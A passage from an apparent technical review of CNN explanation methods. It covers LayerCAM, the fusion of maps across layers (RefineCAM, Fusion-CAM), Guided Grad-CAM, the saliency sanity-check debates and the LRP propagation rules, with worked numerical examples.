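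Grad-CAM's failure at early layers doesn't prove that those layers lack information about the class. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) argues that even shallow layers can extract class-specific information, and it weights their feature maps using layer-wise relevance propagation instead of averaged gradients.

### LayerCAM

In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, proposed a method meant to give reliable maps at any layer. It keeps a separate gradient for each position, as HiResCAM does, but discards the negative ones before adding the feature maps together:

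$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\, \sum_k \max\Big(0,\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If the feature maps have passed through a ReLU, the outer ReLU changes nothing, because every term is already zero or positive.

In the example above, LayerCAM gives the last row of the table, [0, 0, 5, 0]. This marks the top of the rise, which is an improvement on a blank map. But the value is too high, because the class score depends on the height of the rise, which is 3, while LayerCAM shows the level at the top, which is 5. If every value in the feature map were 10 higher, LayerCAM would show 15, but the score would still be 3 because the signed products would be −12 and 15.

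Jiang and colleagues then combined maps from several layers, taking fine detail from the shallow layers and the object's rough location from the deep ones. They tested the combined maps on weakly supervised localisation and segmentation, in which a network trained only on class labels has to find or outline objects. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the combined maps did better on these tasks than single-layer maps.

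LayerCAM has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports 51.7% top-1 localisation accuracy on the ILSVRC2012 validation set, 4.5 points above LayerCAM, which puts LayerCAM at about 47.2%. These are localisation tests, so they don't show whether the newer maps are more faithful.

### Averaging, taking the maximum and multiplying

To combine maps from several layers, software first enlarges them to the size of the input and usually rescales each map's values to between 0 and 1. It then merges the values at each position, and the rule for merging them matters as much as the choice of layers.

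Suppose a shallow map has a value at each of seven time steps, while a deep map has cells only at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, with linear interpolation between them. Both maps respond to an event at step 3. The shallow map also responds to an unrelated slope at step 6, and the deep map has some response at step 7, where the shallow map has none.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
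| Shallow map | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Deep map | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The maximum keeps everything that either map highlights. It preserves the support at step 7, but also the unrelated slope at full strength and the blur around step 3, so the result is no sharper than the deep map. The average weakens both the slope and the blur without removing them. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that averaging the maps of several methods reduces contrast and blurs boundaries.

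The product gives the sharpest peak. It reduces the value at the slope from 0.8 to 0.24 because the deep map is weak there, and it narrows the peak at the event because the shallow map is weak on either side. It also removes the support at step 7.

Averaging the maps from different layers can preserve the class score as their total, whereas multiplying them does not. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling layers without biases, the products of gradient and activation add up to the class score at every layer. In the example of the rise, they are 1 and 2 at the later layer and −2 and 5 at the earlier one, so both maps add up to 3. Their average also adds up to 3 if the maps keep their signs and original scale, and if enlarging them preserves their totals. Rescaling each layer's map before averaging loses this total.

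Multiplying shallow and deep information is older than RefineCAM. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) multiplied shallow and deep feature maps to filter out background noise and sharpen boundaries. Its system improved the best top-5 localisation accuracy by 3.93 points on CUB-200 and 2.13 points on ImageNet. But the system also trained a segmentation model on the resulting maps, so those gains don't show how much the multiplication contributed. Other methods give the layers different weights when combining them, as *Spatial attention-based multilayer fusion method for high-quality class activation map* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2025) does.

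### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, introduced in May 2026, uses the product in its simplest form. The user chooses a layer $l$ and any method that produces a map from one layer. RefineCAM computes that map at layer $l$ and at every deeper layer in a list, enlarges all of them to the size of the image, and multiplies them:

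$$R^c_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}.$$

It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND, because a pixel stays bright only if it is bright at every depth.

They scored the maps with ARCC, a composite of three measures that they proposed in the same paper. $P$ measures pixel removal. It is the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels minus its confidence after removing the most important ones, averaged over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. The test fills each gap with values blended from the surroundings. $X$ is the share of the image that the map highlights, so $1 - X$ measures compactness. $C$ measures self-consistency, which is the correlation between the map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first one. ARCC is the harmonic mean:

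$$\text{ARCC} = 3\Big(\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{1 - X} + \frac{1}{P}\Big)^{-1}.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so a map can't earn a good score through compactness alone.

The main test used 1,000 random ImageNet images and four networks. VGG11 and ResNet18 are conventional convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer one, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer, which combines information across positions using self-attention. Each pair of numbers below gives the ARCC score of the shallowest layer's map, then the score after RefineCAM.

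| Base method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

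RefineCAM improved every base method except Guided Grad-CAM on the three convolutional networks, but it improved only ScoreCAM on Swin-Tiny. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks. It already multiplies a coarse map by a detailed one, so its maps may have little left to filter, and further multiplication may remove useful pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues don't explain why only ScoreCAM improved on Swin-Tiny. Negative values in the feature maps could be a cause, but ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the convolutional networks, has them too.

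Before refinement, LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ at the shallowest layer on all four networks, for example 0.52 against 0.37 on ResNet18. Grad-CAM++ needed the deeper layers to reach 0.51. This fits the argument that early layers need a separate weight for each position.

The scores vary greatly between images. For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18, the standard deviation was 0.29 before refinement and 0.31 after it, about twice the average gain of 0.14. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each mean is about 0.01, so the average gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but RefineCAM may not have improved the map for a given image. The rise from 0.28 to 0.29 for LayerCAM on VGG11 is too small to interpret without the differences for individual images.

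The baseline is a bigger problem. Domeniconi and colleagues compared RefineCAM with Grad-CAM++ and similar methods applied at the shallowest layer, where such maps are noisiest, but most people use those methods at the last convolutional layer. The results show that deep layers can clean up a shallow map, but not that the cleaned map explains the network better than the usual coarse one.

Part of the gain may also come from contrast. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes them smaller, so a product is usually more compact than the original maps. If self-consistency is 0.9 and the removal score is 0.3, reducing the highlighted share from 0.4 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.49 to 0.54, even if the order of the pixels stays the same. Domeniconi and colleagues show the opposite effect on one image by taking the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, which brightened its weaker areas. The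 removal score stayed at 0.71, because it depends only on the order of the pixels, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Raising the shallow map to a power, without a deeper layer, would be a useful control for the main test.

The same issue affects their comparison of fusion rules, which used 100 images and the same four networks.

| Base method | Inverse exponential mean | Geometric mean | Product |
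|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| LayerCAM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The product had the best score for four of the five methods. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that it filters noise more effectively. But the geometric mean of $N$ maps is the $N$th root of their product, so both rules rank the pixels in the same order. The product's lead over the geometric mean must therefore come from the effect of contrast on compactness and self-consistency, rather than from finding better locations. The test did not include a plain average or a maximum.

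The two tests are also hard to reconcile. Refined LayerCAM averages 0.44 over the four networks in the main results, but scores 0.74 in the smaller test. A random choice of images is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the tests probably differed in some other setting.

### What a product cannot recover

Multiplying maps together can only weaken what each one already contains. If one layer's map is zero at some position, the fused map is also zero there, even if the other layers' maps have high values. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM cannot recover important regions that the original maps omit.

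Some evidence exists only in deep layers. In the four-block heart network, the last layer's response to an unusually long gap between heartbeats may appear over the flat part of the trace. The third block covers only 0.28 s at a time, too little to detect the gap, and its features may not activate where the trace is flat. Multiplying the two layers' maps would then erase the evidence or move it onto the edges of the nearest heartbeats, producing a map that is sharper than the last layer's but less faithful to what the network used.

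The maps also have to be free of negative values before they are multiplied. If the signed maps of two layers are −1 and −4 at some position, both values are evidence against the class, but their product is +4. With a third negative value the product would be negative again, so its sign would depend on how many layers the user included. Applying a ReLU to each map first avoids this problem, but it also removes the evidence against the class, so multiplying maps improves resolution without recovering any negative evidence.

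A possible workaround is to fuse the positive and negative parts of the signed map separately. The user would multiply the positive parts across layers, do the same with the magnitudes of the negative parts, and show the two results in different colours. This requires position-wise products of gradient and activation that keep their signs. LayerCAM would not work because it discards the negative gradients first. Because the inhibition map is a product, it would show only inhibition that appears at the same place in every layer.

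### Finer or fuller maps without earlier layers

Some methods improve the map using a single layer. Augmented Grad-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues describe in their review, computes coarse maps for several transformed copies of an image and combines them into a finer one. For a signal, the copies could be shifted in time. In the four-block heart network, shifting the recording by 0, 16, 32 and 48 samples would give four sets of last-layer cells that interleave into a grid with a step of 16 samples instead of 64. Each cell would still depend on 574 samples, so this would reduce the error from the grid but not the blur from the receptive field.

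*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods instead of several layers. It sets the lowest 10% of values in a Grad-CAM map to zero and adds the result to a Score-CAM map, weighting each map according to how much of the class score the network keeps when it receives only the parts of the image that the map highlights. It then fuses this sum, $L_1$, with the weighted Score-CAM map, $L_2$, so the Score-CAM map enters the result twice.

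The last step takes a mixture of the maximum and the average. Where the two maps agree, the maximum gets more weight, and where they disagree, the average does. Writing $d$ for the difference $|L_1 - L_2|$ simplifies the formula:

$$(1 - d)\max(L_1, L_2) + d\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} + \frac{d(1 - d)}{2}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the extra term peaks at 0.125, when $d$ is 0.5. It is zero where the maps agree completely, because the maximum then equals the average. The rule therefore stays close to a plain average. It avoids the gaps that a product leaves but keeps much of the noise that a product would remove.

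Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM on several datasets. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, the average drop in confidence was 26.32% for Grad-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 13.25% for Fusion-CAM. Just adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps gave 17.96%, so the more elaborate steps were not needed for much of the improvement over Grad-CAM.

Average drop favours this kind of method, since a broader map reveals more of the image to the network. As Domeniconi and colleagues point out, a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Fusion-CAM also sets its weights using the network's response to masked images, which is close to what the test measures. Its advantage was smaller on insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or remove pixels in order of importance. Its combined score was 47.86, against 42.96 for Grad-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM, which groups similar feature maps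 and uses them as masks. Fusion-CAM took an average of 3.5 s per map across three datasets, compared with 0.5 s for Group-CAM and 0.02 s for Grad-CAM.

Sahar and colleagues' ADAPT-CAM adapts the calculation to each input. It measures how strongly the class probability responds to each feature map and how quickly that response changes. It gives less weight to feature maps whose gradients change quickly, since those gradients are less reliable. It also compares each activation with its neighbours, in a window whose size depends on how widely the important activations spread across the image. Finally, it ranks the feature maps and gradually reduces the weight of the lower-ranked ones.

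None of these adaptive settings affects the choice of layer, which in convolutional networks is always the last one. The method also keeps only positive gradients, so it discards inhibition. It calculates a contribution for each position but then sums these into a single weight for each feature map. The final map is therefore a weighted sum of whole feature maps and loses the same information as Grad-CAM.

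On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM had an average drop of 19.1%, against 54.1% for Grad-CAM. The other measures differed much less. ADAPT-CAM's insertion score was 0.530 against 0.508, each with a standard error of about 0.013, and its deletion score was slightly better, at 0.084 against 0.093. The 54.1% for Grad-CAM is about twice the 26.32% that Dekdegue and colleagues report for the same method, network and dataset. Differences in test procedure can apparently matter as much as differences between methods, so figures from separate papers do not give a reliable ranking.

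### Choosing a layer

A simpler remedy is to compute ordinary maps at several layers and use only the best one. The risk is choosing it by the wrong measure. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) generated localisation maps at each layer and reported the best result, judged by how well the map matched the annotated object. This suits a method meant to find objects, but it is a poor way to choose an explanation. In the network that recognised cars by a white square in the corner, it would favour the layer whose map best covered the car, hiding the network's reliance on the square.

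Choosing a layer by eye has the same bias, because people tend to prefer a map that matches their expectations. A perturbation test is better, but it can become circular if the researcher picks the highest-scoring layer for every image and then reports those scores. Suppose the scores at four layers are independent, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread that Domeniconi and colleagues found. Picking the best of the four for each image would raise the average by about 0.3, even though no layer is better than the others. Scores at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still exceed the gain from RefineCAM.

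Fixing the layer in advance limits this risk. A researcher can compare layers on a set of validation images, use the best one for all later inputs, and report its score on images not used to choose it. A researcher who chooses a layer separately for each input needs one measure to select the map and a different one to evaluate it. Automating the search does not remove the problem, because the resulting map can only be as faithful as the score being optimized. For example, SSG-CAM, another method in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, selects and fuses layers by differential evolution, which repeatedly mixes candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.

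RefineCAM, Fusion-CAM and ADAPT-CAM were all tested on images. The choice of layer has received less attention for signals. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023), which uses Grad-CAM with a single position index, notes that maps can come from any block and differ in resolution and detail. It uses the last convolutional layer for a clearer, more readable map, and explains that later blocks contain less noise because their features have passed through more max-pooling layers. But pooling also discards the exact timing of a feature, so a smooth map from a late block may mean that the network ignored the fine detail, or only that the map can't show it.

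Researchers can choose a layer more reliably using signals with planted faults, like those in the MathWorks tutorial, because they can measure the timing error at each layer. In the four-block heart network, this would test whether the third block's finer grid reduces the timing error or whether its less specific features produce peaks elsewhere. Researchers could also directly compare the third block's map, the fourth block's map and the product of the two.

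## Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops its backward pass at a convolutional layer. Continuing the pass to the input gives one value per pixel or sample without interpolation, but the gradient map usually looks like noise. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes one rule of the backward pass and produces much cleaner maps. Guided Grad-CAM uses such a map to add fine detail inside the region that Grad-CAM marks for the class. But much of that detail comes from the input and would look similar for another class.

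### The backward rule at a ReLU

Write $f$ for a ReLU's output in the forward pass and $R$ for the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. The plain and guided rules pass on

$$R_{\text{plain}} = \mathbb{1}[f > 0]\,R, \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[f > 0]\,\mathbb{1}[R > 0]\,R,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, set these rules beside that of DeconvNet, an older method that checks only the sign of the gradient.

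| | Active unit | Active unit | Inactive unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming gradient | +2 | −3 | +4 |
| Plain gradient | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Guided backpropagation | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The guided rule applies at every ReLU, so it also discards some support for the class. Suppose the unit with the gradient −3 computes $\max(0, a - b)$. Raising $b$ lowers this unit's output and raises the class score, so the plain gradient is −3 for $a$ and +3 for $b$. The guided rule gives zero for both, so the map loses both the support from $b$ and the inhibition from $a$.

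A guided map can still contain negative values, because the last step back to the input multiplies the gradient by filter weights, which can be negative. If a filter subtracts each sample from the next and receives a gradient of +2, the earlier sample gets −2 and the later one gets +2. The −2 marks the low side of a rise that supports the class, so it is not negative evidence.

### Multiplying the two maps

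Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the input and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map, position by position. In the following example, Grad-CAM has cells at samples 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the signal rises steeply in two places.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Grad-CAM map | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided map | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
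| Guided Grad-CAM | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product places the first rise between samples 2 and 3, which the coarse map could not do. It removes the second rise because Grad-CAM is zero there, and it would do so even if the network had used that rise.

Guided Grad-CAM also discards negative evidence twice. In the earlier example of a peak and a drift, Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the drift, and so does the guided pass, because the drift's feature map has a gradient of −1. Using the signed map would not help unless the same samples also activate the peak filter, because otherwise the −4 at step 4 would be multiplied by a guided value of zero. A user can show the drift by computing both maps for the negated class score, which changes the drift's gradient to +1.

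Multiplying by the guided map can correct some of Grad-CAM's mistakes. The guided value is exactly zero for pixels with no path to the class score, so Guided Grad-CAM would not highlight the blind strip in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. But most pixels do have a path, and where Grad-CAM highlights a region that the network did not rely on, as Draelos and Carin showed it can, the guided map may fill that region with convincing outlines.

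### The human study

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. They chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with exactly two annotated categories and made maps for 90 image-category pairs, using VGG-16 and AlexNet. Forty-three crowd workers saw the maps and chose between the two categories, and each map received nine ratings.

Workers identified the category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Multiplying DeconvNet maps by Grad-CAM raised correct identifications from 53.33% to 61.23%.

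Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by 11 points. It beat guided backpropagation by 17. Guided backpropagation's score below 50% may be chance variation rather than a sign that its maps mislead people about the class. If its maps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, a viewer will tend to give the same answer to both and be right once. With only 90 pairs, a few pictures could then move the average several points from 50%.

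The study did not include Grad-CAM maps on their own, so it shows that the coarse region adds class information to the fine detail, but not that the detail adds anything to the coarse region. In the occlusion test described earlier, adding the detail raised Grad-CAM's rank correlation only slightly.

In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, using images that both had classified correctly, and judged which network was more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16 over the less accurate AlexNet, the average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Workers could thus pick out the better network even from guided backpropagation maps, which gave them little information about the class.

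### Why guided maps resemble the input

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. The proof starts with an untrained network that has random Gaussian weights and consists of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer.

Consider one patch $y$ of the input. Filter $i$ has weights $w_i$ and connects to the class score with weight $V_i$ at that position. The filter contributes to the guided map only if it is active on the patch and $V_i$ is positive. With many filters, the average contribution is approximately

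$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, V)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w^\top y > 0]\big] \;\propto\; \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The active filters point roughly in the direction of the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving the patch's shape. Adding up the overlapping patches redraws the input, whichever class the user chose. The picture appears because guided backpropagation discards negative gradients. In the plain gradient, $V$ keeps its sign and averages zero, so only noise remains.

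The number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of weights per filter. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters. In their experiments, 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognisable cat. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a network without convolutions did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

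This offers another explanation for the reliability ratings. The first filters of VGG-16 have 27 weights each, while AlexNet's have 363, so VGG-16 should redraw a photograph more cleanly even before training. Workers may have preferred the clearer picture.

Training makes the reconstruction selective because filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges, which removes flat patches from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is almost the same for every class in VGG-16, because the weights into different units of its first dense layer have very similar distributions.

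Their tests on the trained network support this. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two random classes changed the plain gradient map far more than the guided one. The guided map also stayed almost unchanged when an imperceptible alteration made the network label a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. When they loaded trained weights layer by layer, the guided map became more selective as they added trained convolutional layers, but it looked nearly the same whether the dense layers were trained or random. Guided maps therefore depend on learned weights, mainly those of the convolutional layers, and reveal little about how the dense layers turn features into a class.

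### The randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general way to find such problems. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying the learned weights should change the map. The paper's main test replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. It then randomises the next layer down and repeats the comparison until no trained weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

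They applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the rank correlation between maps, both with and without the signs of the values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two pictures, and a correlation of local edge directions (HOG).

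In the curves Adebayo and colleagues report, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any of the convolutional networks, however many layers were randomized, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. To calibrate their four similarity measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All four averaged within 0.002 of zero, so the measures do not produce high similarity by default.

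In one example, a network estimated children's bone age from X-rays. Guided maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Both sets of maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network.

In a separate test, the networks were retrained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of a digit, so a viewer could have taken them for a sensible explanation.

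Grad-CAM passed the test with one exception, on Inception v3, where its SSIM scores stayed high, like those of the two guided methods. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth. The test computed SSIM over windows only five pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat at that scale, which leaves little structure to compare.

### Later criticism of the tests

The outcome also depends on the task. In a photograph of a single digit, even a random network responds mainly to the digit, so a good explanation of the trained network may look like a map of the random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks where the correct map should differ from the obvious one.

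For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For another, they added a shape to the digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also joined pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one photograph determine the label. A ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate on these pairs.

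Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks. Its maps for the trained network differed from its maps for a random network, and in the paired photographs they marked the espresso and left out the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from examples rather than by a similarity score, but the differences are plain. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, though they still accept that an explanation must depend on the network.

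This result is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn convolutional filters that don't respond to them, and a guided map would show this. An ordinary ImageNet network needs to recognize both objects, so its convolutional layers keep features for both, and guided maps for the two classes look alike.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measurement itself. For windows $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM contains the factor

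$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero. With standard deviations of 0.1 and the usual constant of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.04, which the test would count as an excellent result. SSIM thus rewards the noisiness of plain gradients, although noise explains nothing.

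They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an input, no set of upper weights can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should stay blank there. In a ResNet-34, class scores remained correlated with their original values after some layers were randomised, partly because skip connections carry values around each layer.

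In an occlusion test, which blurred patches of the image in order of importance, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and two related methods. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses fixed rules to distribute the class score back to the input, also beat them clearly. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation tests should not be used to rank methods. But a guided map can do well in the occlusion test without being specific to a class. In a photograph with one main object, blurring the object's outlines is likely to lower the score of the predicted class, and an edge detector would find many of the same outlines.

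Recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 as a complementary diagnostic and cites the test's known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives an example in which the result depends heavily on the measure. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score small regions of an image, kept an edge-direction correlation of about 0.86 after randomisation, although their rank correlation was low. Both methods take the outlines of those regions from the input, so the outlines stay the same while the importance values change.

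These criticisms weaken the claim that guided maps never depend on the network, but there is still a case against reading the maps as evidence for a class. Intact lower layers cannot explain the X-ray example, in which every weight was random, but input reconstruction can. The class-swapping test of Nie and colleagues uses no randomised weights, so the objections to randomisation don't apply to it.

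### When to trust the fine detail

In an ordinary classifier, the lines in a Guided Grad-CAM map show edges that passed through the convolutional layers, while most of the class-specific information comes from the Grad-CAM region. Stripes inside a region marked "tiger cat" may therefore have determined the classification or may only be the sharpest edges there.

A user can check this by computing the guided map for another class and for the same network with random weights. If the lines look the same in all three maps, they add no evidence about the decision. If they differ, the user should then smooth the stripes while preserving the cat's outline and colour, to test whether the class score depends on the stripes.

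The same caution applies to signals. Nie and colleagues wrote their proof for one-dimensional vectors, so it covers a filter sliding along a recording. On a single-lead heart recording, a filter seven samples long has 7 weights, about a quarter of the 27 in a 3 × 3 colour filter, so fewer filters should be enough to reconstruct the trace. With twelve leads, the filter has 84 weights, and reconstruction should need more filters.

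The QRS complex has the steepest slopes in an ECG, so a guided map that marks every QRS complex may reflect only the shape of the trace. Leads with tall, steep complexes could stand out even in an untrained network. The sharper guided maps in the Wolff-Parkinson-White study therefore do not by themselves show which leads mattered to the diagnosis.

Yona and Greenfeld's design would transfer easily to signals. A researcher could insert two kinds of pulse at random times in each waveform and let only one kind determine the label. If the guided map marks both kinds, its fine timing reflects only the waveform rather than the network's decision. If the map consistently leaves out the irrelevant pulse, the researcher has grounds to use it for timing in that network, and can measure its timing error against the known position of the relevant pulse.

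## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the class score to the input, but it passes back shares of the score instead of gradients. Each neuron receives an amount called its relevance and divides it among its inputs by a fixed rule. The result has one value per pixel or sample, which can be negative. Depending on the rule, LRP could therefore address both the coarse grid and the missing negative evidence in Grad-CAM.

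### Conserving the class score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method by a constraint. Write $R^{(l)}_i$ for the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, with layer 0 as the input and layer $L$ as the output. The total must stay the same at every layer:

$$y^c = \dots = \sum_j R^{(l+1)}_j = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_i R^{(0)}_i.$$

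Positive relevance represents evidence for the class, and negative relevance represents evidence against it.

Many divisions of the score satisfy this conservation constraint, including misleading ones. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a score of 4. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute values gives them 3 and 1, which add up to 4 but make the second input look like supporting evidence. Bach and colleagues use this kind of division to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful.

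### The rules at a single neuron

Suppose neuron $j$ multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$. The contribution of that input is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the neuron's total is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is its bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

If a neuron has inputs [2, 1], weights [3, −2], no bias and a relevance of 4, its inputs contribute 6 and −2. These contributions sum to 4, so the basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of [6, −2].

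The fraction can become very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the example neuron returns [4.8, −1.6] and loses the remaining 0.8. The rule mainly suppresses weakly active neurons. A neuron with a total of 0.1 would pass on only 9% of its relevance, compared with 90% for one with a total of 9. Biases can also absorb relevance, so the input values may not add up exactly to the class score even under the basic rule.

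The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z^+_{ij}$ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z^-_{ij}$ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Leaving out the biases, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_h z^+_{hj}} - \beta\, \frac{z^-_{ij}}{\sum_h z^-_{hj}} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

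Bach and colleagues write $\beta$ with the opposite sign, so in their paper the two numbers add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, also called the z-plus rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_h z^+_{hj}}\, R_j.$$

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
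| Positive-only | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The network and the input are the same in every row, but the relevance assigned to the second input ranges from 0 to −4. Removing the inputs one at a time doesn't identify a correct row either. If the neuron ends in a ReLU, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 4 to 0, and setting the second to zero raises it from 4 to 6. These effects correspond to [4, −2], which none of the rules returns.

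The alpha-beta rule can also make weak inhibition look strong. Suppose the second weight is −0.02 instead of −2, and the neuron's output and relevance are both 5.98. The basic rule gives the second input −0.02. The alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 gives it −5.98, because that rule always assigns the negative contributions a total of −β times the neuron's relevance, however small they are.

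### How relevance reaches individual samples

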